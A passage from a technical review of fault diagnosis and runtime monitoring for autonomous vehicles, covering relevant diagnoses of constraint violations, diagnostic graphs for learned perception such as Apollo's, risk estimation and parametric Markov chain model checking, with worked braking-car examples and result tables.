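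Such coincidences can be common, judging by Goyal and colleagues' simulations, in which many perception failures occurred without a crash. Recovery software that reacts to every fault in a diagnosis may spend time on one that doesn't matter or choose the wrong manoeuvre.

Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (2026), define a diagnosis that depends on the constraint. In one example, generators supply electrical lines, called buses, through circuit breakers. The constraint is that bus 1 must work if generator 1 or generator 2 is on. Generator 1 is on, generator 2 is off on purpose, and bus 1 has no power. A sensor also shows that generator 2's breaker is open although it should be closed. The ordinary diagnosis is that both generators' breakers have stuck open. Generator 2's breaker could cause a violation if generator 2 were supplying the power, but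 generator 2 is off, so only generator 1's breaker explains why bus 1 has no power.

### The definition of a relevant diagnosis

Bozzano and colleagues call the constraint PROP and assume that SD and OBS together imply that it is violated. If a violation is only possible, the verdict is unknown and the method doesn't apply yet.

The definition uses a counterfactual test, which asks whether the violation would still have occurred without certain faults:

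1. Choose a set of faults Δ that is consistent with SD and all the observations.
2. Choose some of these faults, Δ′, and suppose that they are absent.
3. Keep a subset OBS′ of the observations that is consistent with this supposition.
4. Check whether the violation still follows.

In symbols, Δ′ is irrelevant if, for some OBS′ ⊆ OBS,

SD ∧ OBS′ ∧ φ(Δ ∖ Δ′) is consistent and implies ¬PROP

where φ(Δ ∖ Δ′) states that the faults in Δ but not in Δ′ are present and all other faults are absent. A relevant diagnosis is what remains of Δ after removing as many irrelevant faults as possible.

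The third step discards observations because they often reveal the fault directly. For example, a camera reading of 40 m is incompatible with a healthy camera and a true gap of 30 m, so we can only ask what would have happened with a healthy camera after discarding the reading. Discarding observations can't make a violation follow from the same faults if it didn't before, because anything that follows from the remaining facts also follows from the full set.

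### Which fault explains the short gap?

Suppose the model takes the true gap of 30 m as given and has fault variables for the camera and the brakes. The required gap is 26.25 m with healthy brakes and 45 m with weak ones. The observed camera reading of 40 m and deceleration of 3 m/s² are consistent only with Δ = {camera, brakes}.

To test the camera, we suppose it is healthy and discard its reading. The brakes still need 45 m and the gap is still 30 m, so the violation still follows and the camera is irrelevant. To test the brakes, we suppose they are healthy and discard the deceleration. The required gap is now 26.25 m, less than the actual 30 m, so there is no violation. The only relevant diagnosis is {brakes}.

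The result is the same if the monitor can't determine which distance sensors are wrong. The true gap is then either about 30 m or about 40 m, both shorter than 45 m, so the car can react to the weak brakes before the monitor resolves the disagreement.

However, the model so far doesn't explain why the gap is 30 m. Suppose a planner, the software that decides how the car drives, uses the camera to keep a gap of 40 m. With a healthy camera, the true gap would then be 38–42 m. The next table adds the planner to the model, along with a reliable lidar that measures the true gap.

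| Model | Deceleration | Required gap | True gap | Gap with a healthy camera | Relevant diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap taken as given | 3 m/s² | 45 m | 30 m | 30 m | {brakes} |
| With planner | 3 m/s² | 45 m | 30 m | 38–42 m | {brakes} |
| With planner | 4.5 m/s² | 32.5 m | 30 m | 38–42 m | {camera, brakes} |
| With planner, camera reads 15 m too high | 3 m/s² | 45 m | 25 m | 38–42 m | {camera} or {brakes} |

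If the brakes are at half strength, adding the planner doesn't make the camera relevant, because even the 42 m available with a healthy camera would be too short. If the brakes can instead decelerate at 4.5 m/s², a healthy camera would have left enough room to stop. Healthy brakes would also have been enough, because the car would have needed only 26.25 m of the available 30 m. The violation required both faults, so the diagnosis includes both.

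In the last row, either fault alone would violate the constraint. The camera error reduces the gap to 25 m, which is too short even for healthy brakes, and the weak brakes need 45 m to stop. The method therefore returns two separate diagnoses. The car has to deal with both faults, since correcting only one would leave the constraint violated.

A list of alternative diagnoses can also mean that the cause is uncertain. In one of Bozzano and colleagues' examples, three lights share a switch and are all off, although the switch is on. The constraint requires only the first two lights to be on, so the relevant diagnoses are a broken switch, a broken first light and a broken second light. Replacing the switch might be enough or might achieve nothing. Recovery software therefore also needs the ordinary diagnosis, because it shows which faults are certainly present.

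### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that a system without faults satisfies the constraint:

SD implies (no faults → PROP)

This excludes some real situations. If a pedestrian steps into the road 20 m ahead, a car with healthy brakes can't stop in time from 15 m/s. If the model allows this, the method returns the empty set as its only diagnosis, even if the brakes are also weak. The violation didn't require a fault, but the car still has to take its weak brakes into account.

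The second assumption is that adding faults never restores the constraint. Formally, if a violation is possible with the set of faults Δ, it is also possible with every larger set that contains Δ. This is plausible for broken lights but less so for a car with a planner. Suppose one fault in the model makes the camera read 10 m too low. To keep a camera reading of 40 m, the planner would leave a true gap of 50 m, enough even for brakes at half strength. The camera fault would then prevent a violation that the weak brakes would otherwise cause. The definition covers only faults that are present, so it can't represent that the violation happened partly because the camera was *not* faulty. Learned detectors commonly err in both directions, so engineers would need to check this assumption carefully.

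### Other ways to explain a violation

The counterfactual test comes from research on actual causality, particularly Halpern and Pearl's definitions. These allow many kinds of variable as causes of the violation, such as the car's speed or the obstacle's position. Bozzano and colleagues consider only faults, which is usually more useful for choosing a repair. They also consider sets of faults, whereas Halpern and Pearl's original definition may restrict causes to single conditions. Halpern's later version allows sets but gives different results when several faults are jointly necessary or separately sufficient.

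In model-based safety analysis, engineers work out at design time which combinations of faults, called cut sets, could violate a constraint. Cut sets don't depend on what the sensors later measure. For a car with a planner and brakes that may weaken to a deceleration of 3 m/s², {brakes} would be a cut set whether or not the brakes are currently weak.

Some methods explain a violation using only the constraint and a recorded run, or trace, without a model of the system. Stratan, Mandrioli and Bianculli (2025) illustrate the need for such explanations with a program whose variable must stay below 10. A conventional monitor reports only that the program failed the check, and an engineer still has to find out why. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic* (2024) starts with a set of candidate explanations and improves them with an evolutionary algorithm. Its evaluation included 34 experiments on 17 combinations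 of a trace and a violated requirement.

For the braking car, such a method might show when the gap became too short and whether the gap or the speed changed at that moment. This is useful if engineers have no reliable model of the system. But the method can't show that the brakes are weak if neither the constraint nor the trace includes braking strength.

### Preparing the diagnosis before operation

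The counterfactual test involves many combinations of faults and discarded observations, so running it from scratch after an alarm could take too long. Bozzano and colleagues do most of the computation in advance by compiling the test into a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node represents a true-or-false variable and has one branch for each value. Following the branches leads to an answer of true or false. Identical parts appear only once, which often keeps the graph small, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

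The observations aren't known in advance, so the formula has a placeholder for each one, along with a variable that determines whether the counterfactual test keeps or discards it. The software then eliminates these keep-or-discard variables and the system's internal variables, leaving a diagram that contains only the fault variables and the placeholders. During operation, the monitor fills in the placeholders with the current observations and reads off every set of faults that leads to "true".

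In the first braking model, where the gap is given, the camera reading never affects the answer, so the finished diagram would have no node for it. Low deceleration would lead directly to {brakes}.

Darwiche had already shown, in *Model-Based Diagnosis using Structured System Descriptions*, how a single logical sentence can represent all the consistency-based diagnoses of a system. Bozzano and colleagues add the test for relevance and compare two ways of using the diagram. Their enumerative algorithm lists the sets of faults that fit the observations and removes the irrelevant faults from each. The number of sets can grow exponentially, but they prove that it is enough to check the sets that aren't contained in a larger one. Their symbolic algorithm builds the search for these sets into the diagram and doesn't need to list them.

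### Experiments on house circuits and generators

Bozzano and colleagues tested the algorithms on two kinds of electrical system. One is a house circuit with lights, sockets, switches and circuit breakers, based on an example in the textbook section *Proving by Contradiction*. They connected 3 to 12 of these houses to the same power source. The other has 3 to 5 generators and the same number of buses. A generator can fail by staying off, and a breaker can stick open or closed. A bus also breaks if it receives power from more than one source.

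The models had between 76 and 325 variables, and the monitor could observe between 10% and 100% of the system's state variables. Bozzano and colleagues generated the cases randomly and made sure that the observations implied a violation.

| | House circuits | Generator systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare the diagram | 0.26–278 s | 1.1–1,254 s |
| Time for one diagnosis | 0.0001–0.04 s | 0.0001–0.03 s |
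| Ordinary diagnoses with irrelevant faults | 24–65% | 76–80% |
| Average number of faults removed from these | 1.6–3.7 | 1.6–3.7 |
| Most faults removed from one diagnosis | 9 | 8 |

Both algorithms took about the same time to prepare, but the symbolic one diagnosed faults faster. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.6 m in 0.04 s, so that delay would be acceptable for many driving decisions if an on-board computer could match the server processor used in the tests. The preparation times leave out building a diagram of each system description, which Bozzano and colleagues did beforehand without a time limit. Engineers would have to repeat the preparation whenever the model's structure changed.

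The percentages show that irrelevant faults can be common, but these percentages depend on how the cases were generated. Random combinations of faults are likely to include some unrelated to the violated constraint. In a well-maintained system where faults usually occur one at a time, an ordinary diagnosis would probably contain fewer irrelevant faults. The experiments also don't measure whether recovery software makes better decisions with the shorter diagnoses.

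### From electrical circuits to a moving car

The method diagnoses faults from observations at a single moment, so it can miss an earlier fault that caused the violation. Suppose the camera overstated the gap three seconds ago, which led the planner to let the car get too close. If the camera now reads correctly, the method would find no fault in it. Bozzano and colleagues plan to extend their definition to constraints over time and to temporary faults.

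Other diagnosis methods already include time. *SMT-Based Validation of Timed Failure Propagation Graphs*, by Bozzano et al., describes graphs that engineers in industry use to represent how failures spread through a system. Bozzano et al. also warn that the quality of a diagnosis depends strongly on the quality of the model. For example, if the car's model has a fault variable for the brakes but none for the road, the diagnosis on a wet road will be {brakes}.

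The published algorithms also work only with true-or-false variables. An engineer would have to replace the car's deceleration with categories such as "normal" and "weak", and the boundary between them could affect the diagnosis. When the model includes the planner, the camera is relevant at 4.5 m/s² but irrelevant at 3 m/s², so a single category for weak brakes would be too coarse. Bozzano and colleagues expect the method to work with numerical constraints if it uses a different kind of solver, but they didn't test this.

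The method doesn't use probabilities, so it can't rank alternative diagnoses or give less weight to an unreliable observation. It also treats faults as separate, although fog might affect the camera and the lidar together. Bozzano and colleagues list three topics for future work: probabilities, common causes, and checking whether a system's sensors provide enough information to identify the relevant diagnosis.

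Neither benchmark contains a learned component. A stuck breaker is a persistent fault with a clear effect on the circuit, but a neural network can measure one obstacle incorrectly and the next correctly. The monitor often has to infer the network's error from another sensor, which may also be wrong.

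## Diagnosing faults in learned perception

In the example of the braking car, a single measurement could contradict the assumption that the brakes were healthy, because healthy brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². A monitor has no equation for the correct output of a neural network that detects obstacles, so it has to compare the output with data from another sensor, an earlier image or a statistical summary of the training data.

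The other sensor often relies on a neural network too. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of two classifiers trained on similar data. If both give an object the same wrong label, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

### Checks on a single network

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much a new input differs from the training data or how uncertain the network is about it. It raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. For example, if a vision network was trained only on daylight images, the detector should flag an image taken at night.

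Conformal prediction turns a single reading into an interval. Engineers run the network on, say, 1,000 labelled images that it didn't train on, and sort the errors by size. If the 951st smallest error is 2 m, the interval "reading ± 2 m" contains the true distance at least 95% of the time, provided the new images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones.

When the camera reads 40 m for an obstacle at 30 m, the 95% interval runs from 38 to 42 m, and nothing in it shows that it misses the true distance. The 95% is also an average over all images, so if 5% of them are foggy, the interval could contain the true distance 99% of the time in clear air and only 19% of the time in fog. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs has a different weakness, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

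Neither check locates a fault well. A strange image may come from fog, a dirty lens, a damaged camera or a rare object, and these causes require different responses. A check on the camera network also doesn't show whether the lidar is reliable, or whether the wrong distance has reached the software that plans the car's route.

### The diagnostic graph

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone combine many such checks without examining the networks' internals. Their method starts from a list of modules, such as a camera detector, and the outputs they produce, such as a list of obstacles. Engineers use a hazard analysis to identify one or more failure modes for each module and output in advance, and they can add an "unknown" mode for failures they didn't foresee. At any moment, each failure mode is either active or inactive.

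Modules and outputs have separate failure modes because the two kinds of diagnosis have different uses. The car uses output diagnosis to avoid relying on faulty outputs, while engineers and accident investigators use module diagnosis to decide which module to examine.

A diagnostic test checks a set of failure modes, called its scope, and either passes or fails. An unfamiliar-input detector can be a test with one failure mode in its scope, while a comparison between two sensors has at least two. For the braking car, with a threshold of 2.5 m, the camera–lidar and camera–radar comparisons fail and the lidar–radar comparison passes.

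Antonante and colleagues call the pattern of test results a syndrome. They add prior relations, which engineers know without running a test. For example, a module must have failed if its output is wrong, and some failure modes cannot occur together. The diagnostic graph has a node for every failure mode, test and prior relation, and lines connect each test or relation to the failure modes it involves.

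The graph can also cover several moments in time. Engineers make a copy for each moment and add tests between the copies, such as a check that an obstacle hasn't vanished while it should still be in view.

### Three ways to infer the faults

The simplest method finds the fewest active failure modes that satisfy every test result and relation. For the braking car, a wrong camera position alone explains both failed comparisons. This criterion is stricter than Reiter's definition of a minimal diagnosis, which would also include the pair of lidar and radar faults.

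A second method looks for the most probable set of faults. It uses a factor graph, which assigns a probability to each test result and prior relation and multiplies these probabilities. Finding this set exactly can take too long in a large graph, so Antonante and colleagues use an approximation called belief propagation.

A graph neural network can also be trained to do the diagnosis. It represents each test result and failure mode as a node with a few numbers, repeatedly updates these using the numbers of neighbouring nodes, and then classifies each failure mode as active or inactive. It learns the update rules from labelled examples. An engineer can measure and correct the probabilities in a factor graph, but not the network's weights.

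### A camera–lidar test with probabilities

For the factor graph, Antonante and colleagues propose a "noisy-OR" formula:

P(pass) = ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ · (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

The product runs over the failure modes in the test's scope. The variable fᵢ is 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 otherwise. dᵢ is the probability that the test detects failure mode i when it is active, and aᵢ is the probability of a false alarm when it is inactive.

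Suppose the camera–lidar test detects 90% of camera faults and 80% of lidar faults, with false-alarm probabilities of 2% and 1%. Before the test, the probability of a fault is 5% for the camera and 2% for the lidar, and the faults are independent.

| Situation | Probability of a pass | Probability of a fail | Probability of this situation after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.0% | 3.0% | 31.5% |
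| Camera fault only | 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9% | 90.1% | 50.1% |
| Lidar fault only | 0.98 × 0.20 = 19.6% | 80.4% | 17.3% |
| Both faults | 0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0% | 98.0% | 1.1% |

A camera fault is the most probable explanation, but there is almost a one-in-three chance that nothing is wrong. If a camera–radar test also fails, and the radar has the same figures as the lidar, the probability of a camera fault rises from 51% to 95%.

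The last row of the table shows a weakness of the formula. Each fault has its own chance of triggering the test, so two faults make a failed test more likely than one. With similar networks, two faults can make a failed test less likely, because the wrong outputs may agree. Suppose fog causes both faults together 1% of the time, the overall fault rates stay the same, and the test passes in 90% of the cases where fog causes both faults. After a pass, the probability that both sensors are wrong is about 1 in 100. With independent faults and the noisy-OR formula, it would be about 1 in 46,000.

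Antonante and colleagues' framework also accepts a separate probability for every combination of faults, which would solve this problem. But engineers would need data on how often the networks fail together, and joint failures are rare in most datasets.

### How many faults can the tests tell apart?

A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if every possible pattern of test results correctly identifies all active failure modes when at most κ are active. The idea comes from 1960s research on groups of computers that test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted it to perception.

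Identifying up to κ faults among components that test one another requires at least 2κ + 1 components. If each pair is compared, the braking car's three distance sensors are enough to identify one faulty sensor but not two, as in Al-Eryani's result on corrupt sensors.

Adding components doesn't help diagnosis unless there are enough tests between them. In an example from Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, five computers form a ring and each tests only the next one. Five computers would be enough to diagnose two faults, but each must also have at least κ = 2 testers, and here each has only one. Suppose computer 5 reports that computer 1 is faulty, computer 1 reports that computer 2 is faulty, and all other tests pass. Computer 1 may be the only faulty one, with its report about computer 2 false, or both may be faulty.

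Diagnosability also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone define three kinds and calculate the diagnosability of the graph they built for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software:

| Active failure modes in the test's scope | OR test | Weak-OR test | Weaker-OR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Some but not all | Fail | Fail | Pass or fail |
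| All | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| Diagnosability of the Apollo graph | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Similar networks can make the same mistake, which rules out the OR test. A comparison of positions may not qualify as a Weak-OR test either. If the camera overstates a distance by 3 m and the lidar overstates it by 1 m, only the camera's error is above the 2.5 m limit, but the readings differ by 2 m, so the test passes. The test is then a Weaker-OR test, for which the graph provides no guarantees. A diagnosability of 0 means that even a single fault might go unidentified, though the diagnosis can still be correct.

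### A statistical bound on mistakes

When tests are unreliable, engineers can instead measure how many mistakes a diagnosis method makes on labelled samples. A mistake is a failure mode that the method reports as active when it is inactive, or the reverse. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ,

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the samples + N · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where N is the number of failure modes and m is the number of samples. The Apollo graph has 16 failure modes. At 95% confidence, the second term, the margin, is:

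| Labelled samples | Margin |
|---|---|
| 165 | 1.69 mistakes |
| 1,000 | 0.69 mistakes |
| 10,000 | 0.22 mistakes |

The first row corresponds to the size of Antonante and colleagues' test set. Their factor graph classified 93.3% of the failure modes correctly, making about 1.1 mistakes per sample, so the bound would be about 2.8. The bound gives every mistake the same weight, whether the monitor fails to flag a missed pedestrian or a van that the camera labelled as a lorry.

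The formula requires independent samples from the same distribution as future driving, and the diagnosis method must not have been trained on them. Engineers could choose one random moment from each of 1,000 trips, with roads, weather and traffic in the proportions that the car will meet. They would then have to determine the true state of all 16 failure modes at each moment, probably with better sensors or human labelling. If a change to a network or a move to another city altered the distribution, they would need new samples.

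The Apollo samples don't meet these conditions. The software took one every 0.3 s, so the 1,650 samples amount to about eight minutes of driving, and neighbouring samples are nearly the same. The samples also come from ten scenarios that Antonante and colleagues designed to be difficult.

### The Apollo experiment

The 2022 experiment ran entirely in the LGSVL driving simulator. The monitor covered four modules: neural networks for the camera and the lidar, a radar detector, and fusion software that merges their lists of obstacles. Each module had one failure mode, and its output had three: a missed or falsely detected obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 m, and a wrong class.

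The four outputs form six pairs. For each pair, separate tests compared the number, positions and classes of obstacles in the area that both sensors covered, making 18 tests in total. If the camera misses a pedestrian but detects a non-existent one elsewhere, the number of obstacles still matches, and only the position test might reveal the error.

The scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road, at different times of day and in different weather. Antonante and colleagues used two simple rules as baselines. One marks everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty, and the other marks only the least reliable component, in the order camera, lidar, fusion, radar.

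| Method | All failure modes correct | Output failure modes correct | Module failure modes correct | Presence of any fault correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network overall | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame the least reliable | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything in scope | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

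The factor graph was the most accurate method overall, but it beat a rule that needs no training by less than one percentage point, and that rule was better at identifying faulty modules. These accuracies also give credit for correctly leaving inactive failure modes inactive. The factor graph found only 67% of the active failure modes, though 85% of those it reported were active.

Simple rules were also better at detecting whether any fault was present. They raise an alarm whenever a test fails, while the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm after any failed test and use the factor graph to locate the fault.

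Using a graph that covered two moments instead of one raised the factor graph's accuracy slightly, to 93.6%, but lowered that of the smallest explanation to 89.3%. All the methods took less than 4 ms except a 64-layer graph neural network, which took 20 ms or more.

In another scenario that the monitor hadn't trained on, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 s before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and needed 1.4 s to stop. In ten more runs with different light and weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.5 s and raised no false alarms. The monitor didn't control the car, so these figures show how much time was available to respond, but not whether a response would have worked.

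However, the alarm stopped before the collision. For a few metres the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the lidar missed it. Their lists of obstacles agreed, so every test passed and the monitor reported no fault. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could keep a record of an obstacle that has left a sensor's field of view. This would help with the deer, but not with an obstacle that no sensor had detected.

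### Does the fault matter for the drive?

A car that stopped for every perception fault would make little progress. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to estimate in advance whether a fault makes the car's planned motion dangerous. The relevant diagnosis in Bozzano and colleagues' work instead identifies which faults explain a violation that has already occurred.

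Their method compares the scene as the car perceives it with an alternative scene that corrects the fault. If the camera misses a car that the radar detects, the alternative scene includes that car. A prediction network generates possible movements of the other road users in both scenes, and the software gives each outcome a danger score. The relative risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the score in the perceived scene, B is the score in the alternative scene, and θ is a threshold that a chosen share p of the scores in the perceived scene don't exceed. R is high if the planned motion looks safe in the perceived scene but is probably dangerous in the alternative one. If the missed car is on the far side of a barrier, the two scenes are about equally dangerous and R stays low. The software raises an alarm if a statistical lower bound on R is above 0.9.

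Antonante, Veer and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios with perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. They counted an alarm as correct if the scenario ended in a collision, and used this to calculate precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average time from alarm to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 81% | 92% | 4.7 s |
| Probability of collision | 28% | 92% | 4.3 s |
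| Worst case, where both vehicles steer towards a collision | 24% | 96% | 7.1 s |

The relative-risk method missed two collisions and raised five false alarms. This is a large improvement in precision, but the test did not include diagnosis. The software built each alternative scene by adding a small amount of noise to the simulator's true positions, as if a monitor had already identified the fault correctly. The method would probably do worse with a monitor that misses a third of active failure modes.

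The statistical guarantee doesn't cover these results either. They use p = 0.99 and 1,000 samples per scene, but for that p the published formula gives a positive lower bound on R only with at least about 15,000 samples.

Speed is another limitation. The calculation took 0.29 s on average, and the braking car would travel 4.4 m in that time, more than its margin of 3.75 m. Predicting movements took about three quarters of the calculation time, so a faster prediction network would help.

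### Diagnosis without a second sensor

Some systems have no other sensor to compare with. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, diagnose faults in a single camera from the pattern of results across several checks, such as the image's sharpness, the number of recognisable points in it and how far those points move between images. They record the result of each check under each known fault in simulation. During operation, the monitor compares its results with these records and updates the probability of each fault.

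The monitor can also choose a movement that makes the faults easier to distinguish. For instance, if a spacecraft near an asteroid turned slightly, the asteroid would move in the image but a damaged patch of the lens would stay in the same place. Han and colleagues simulated such a spacecraft with three faults: a damaged lens, a scene that rotates too fast, and a view with too few recognisable points. Every method they compared identified severe faults within 0.4 s, but only the one that chose its movements identified the mild faults.

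They also found that the same fault produces different results from different viewpoints, so a fixed threshold for a check can cause false alarms. Their method assumes that only one fault is present at a time. The simulated camera system used geometric equations to locate known points on the asteroid, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a neural network.

Another option is to correct the network's output without finding the cause of the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes software that uses data to estimate which true situations are compatible with a given output. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, the car was always safe with perfect perception, but its learned perception led to an unsafe result in 45. The correction made 33 of these safe. In the other 12, the true situation was sometimes outside the range the software had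 derived from the data.

### Tests on real vehicles

Faults spread between modules, so a single broken sensor can trigger many alarms. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a monitor for automated shuttles that uses a graph of the dependencies between modules. When a module fails, the monitor sets the modules that depend on it to "ignore" so that they don't appear as separate faults. In one test, the engineers made the shuttle's localisation fail, and the monitor immediately set perception to "ignore". In another, localisation briefly appeared faulty because one of its own checks reacted faster than the check on the part that had failed. These tests involved whole subsystems failing, which is easier to recognise than a working network producing a plausible but wrong output.

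*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports an initial evaluation on a test vehicle with two neural networks, one for the camera and one for the lidar. The camera network classified a poster as a truck, while the lidar network didn't assign it to any vehicle class. Comparing the two outputs is useful here because the camera records appearance and the lidar measures shape, and a poster of a truck is flat. The vehicle also had a camera-only anomaly monitor, which triggered an emergency stop and began recording data for later training when an object of a familiar class behaved in an unfamiliar way. Individual scenes like these show that the monitors can run on a vehicle, but not how often they would be right.

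Perception models have also failed together in real driving. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the models all missed the sign at first and detected it late. While they all missed it, a test that compared their outputs would have found no fault.

Perception modules can fail together even if they weren't trained similarly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that fusion software often assumes that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements are consistent. A frozen image or a delay can corrupt the data before fusion. If a sensor's mounting shifts, every position it reports may be wrong although the sensor appears healthy. An engineer can add such faults to a diagnostic graph as failure modes, but each needs its own test, such as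 a time stamp check for delays or a regular calibration check.

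## Computing the probability of a violation during operation

Some perception errors escape every test, so it is useful to compute the probability that the car will act on a wrong reading and check whether it is below a limit that engineers chose in advance. This is more useful than requiring the detector never to err or constraining only the gap. A detector can err in 1% of its readings without being broken in the way that a worn brake is, so every car would eventually violate a constraint that it must never err. A constraint on the gap gives the same verdict, "satisfied", whether the reading is almost certainly right or quite possibly wrong.

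### Turning a Markov chain into a formula

A monitor can compute the probability of a violation with a parametric Markov chain, in which some transition probabilities are symbols, such as p, or expressions, such as 1 − p. Engineers use parametric model checking once, before operation, to derive a formula for the probability of reaching a chosen state, such as a collision. The formula is a ratio of two polynomials in the symbols. During operation, the monitor substitutes its latest estimates for the symbols.

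Suppose a camera reading is correct with probability p. With probability q, a plausibility check rejects the reading and the camera takes another. Otherwise the reading is wrong but the car accepts it, which has probability 1 − p − q. Let w be the probability that the car eventually acts on a wrong reading. Either the current reading is wrong and accepted, or the check rejects it and the car is back where it started, with the same w ahead of it:

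w = (1 − p − q) + q·w

Solving for w gives

w = (1 − p − q) / (1 − q)

Model checkers reach the same result by state elimination, which *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) describes step by step. If a state has a loop to itself with probability q, the algorithm removes the loop and divides the state's other transition probabilities by 1 − q. Then it removes the state and connects its predecessors directly to its successors. The earlier formula for the fruit-picking robot has a similar denominator because that robot also retries.

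With p = 0.95 and q = 0.04, w is 0.01/0.96, or 1.04%. If the estimates worsen to p = 0.90 and q = 0.08, w rises to 0.02/0.92, or 2.17%. With a limit of 2%, the monitor would change its verdict from satisfied to violated. Computing the new w takes two subtractions and a division.

### Sensitivity and intervals

The formula also shows which parameter matters most. The derivative of w is −1/(1 − q) with respect to p and −p/(1 − q)² with respect to q. At the original values these are −1.04 and −1.03, so the two parameters seem equally important. But each derivative holds the other parameter fixed, so any change comes at the expense of the wrong readings, or adds to them. It is clearer to move one percentage point of the readings from one outcome to another:

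| Change | p | q | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.04% |
| From correct to wrong | 0.94 | 0.04 | 2.08% |
| From wrong to rejected | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0% |
| From correct to rejected | 0.94 | 0.05 | 1.05% |

The risk depends mainly on how many wrong readings pass the check. Rejecting a few more good readings hardly affects the risk, though it takes more time.

Suppose that p is only known to lie between 0.94 and 0.96, which is roughly the 95% interval from 1,800 independent readings. With q fixed at 0.04, w lies between 0 and 2.08%, so the verdict on the 2% limit is "unknown". Halving the width of the interval for p would take four times as many readings.

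Engineers can make better use of the same data by directly estimating w, the share of wrong readings among the accepted ones, if they can find out which readings were wrong. Of 1,800 readings, the check would accept about 1,728, and 18 of those would be wrong, which gives an interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%, entirely below the limit. The interval for p was less informative because most of the uncertainty in p is about how many readings the check rejects, which has little effect on w.

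When several parameters have intervals, the confidence in the result also falls. Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, give an example in which two web services each work with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and a program needs only one of them. The program then succeeds with a probability between 0.96 and 0.99. If each input interval has 95% confidence, the interval for the result has only about 90% confidence.

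### Why formulas grow, and how splitting the model helps

Removing a state with three predecessors and four successors can create twelve new transitions, each with a longer expression than the transitions it replaces. Loops add denominators, and common factors often don't cancel. Fang and colleagues measured the effect on models of a currency-trading system in which every operation can use one or more interchangeable services. They compared Storm, a widely used model checker, with their own tool, which splits the model into fragments, and gave each tool an hour per model.

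| How each operation uses its services | States | Storm: time, arithmetic operations in formula | With fragments: time, arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 11 | 0.02 s, 157 | 2.6 s, 228 |
| Two, tried in turn | 17 | 2.3 s, 35,488 | 2.7 s, 479 |
| One of five, chosen at random | 41 | 620 s, 593,426 | 10.7 s, 7,508 |
| Two, tried in turn with retries | 29 | No result | 5.3 s, 3,068 |
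| Five, tried in turn with retries | 65 | No result | 1,562 s, 385,893 |

Six extra states made Storm's formula more than 200 times as long. Storm found a formula for 8 of the 21 models, PRISM (another standard model checker) for 4, and the fragment tool for all 21.

A fragment is a group of states with a single entrance. The tool calculates the probability of leaving the fragment through each exit, replaces the fragment with one state, and analyses the smaller model. This produces several short formulas instead of one long one. In a larger model of the car, the camera's retry loop could be a fragment with two exits, "correct" and "wrong", so the monitor would compute w once and use it wherever it appears in the model.

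Some fragments recur in many systems. In *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (2018), Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson had experts identify these fragments in advance and stored a formula for each. Fang and colleagues' tool finds fragments automatically, but it can't split a group of states in which every state can be reached from every other.

Another way to handle long formulas is to store each repeated sub-expression only once. Gainer and colleagues do this by keeping all expressions in one graph, and report analyses 20 to 120 times faster than with ordinary ratios of polynomials. Engineers can calculate before operation how long the graph will take to evaluate, which suits a monitor with a fixed time limit.

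Engineers can avoid much of the problem by leaving only a few probabilities as symbols. For a car, the braking probabilities might change during operation while many others stay fixed. In a vending-machine model with 92 states, Storm computed the formula in 0.002 s when 1% of the parameters remained symbolic, but found no formula within an hour when all of them did. Splitting took 40 s and 93 s in these two cases, respectively.

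The formulas are derived before operation, so a slow derivation is acceptable. Evaluating them is fast. For one trading model, a laptop evaluated a set of formulas with 1,456 operations in 0.002 s. However, none of these timing tests involved a vehicle, and engineers would have to derive the formulas again if the model's structure changed.

### From error table to transition probabilities

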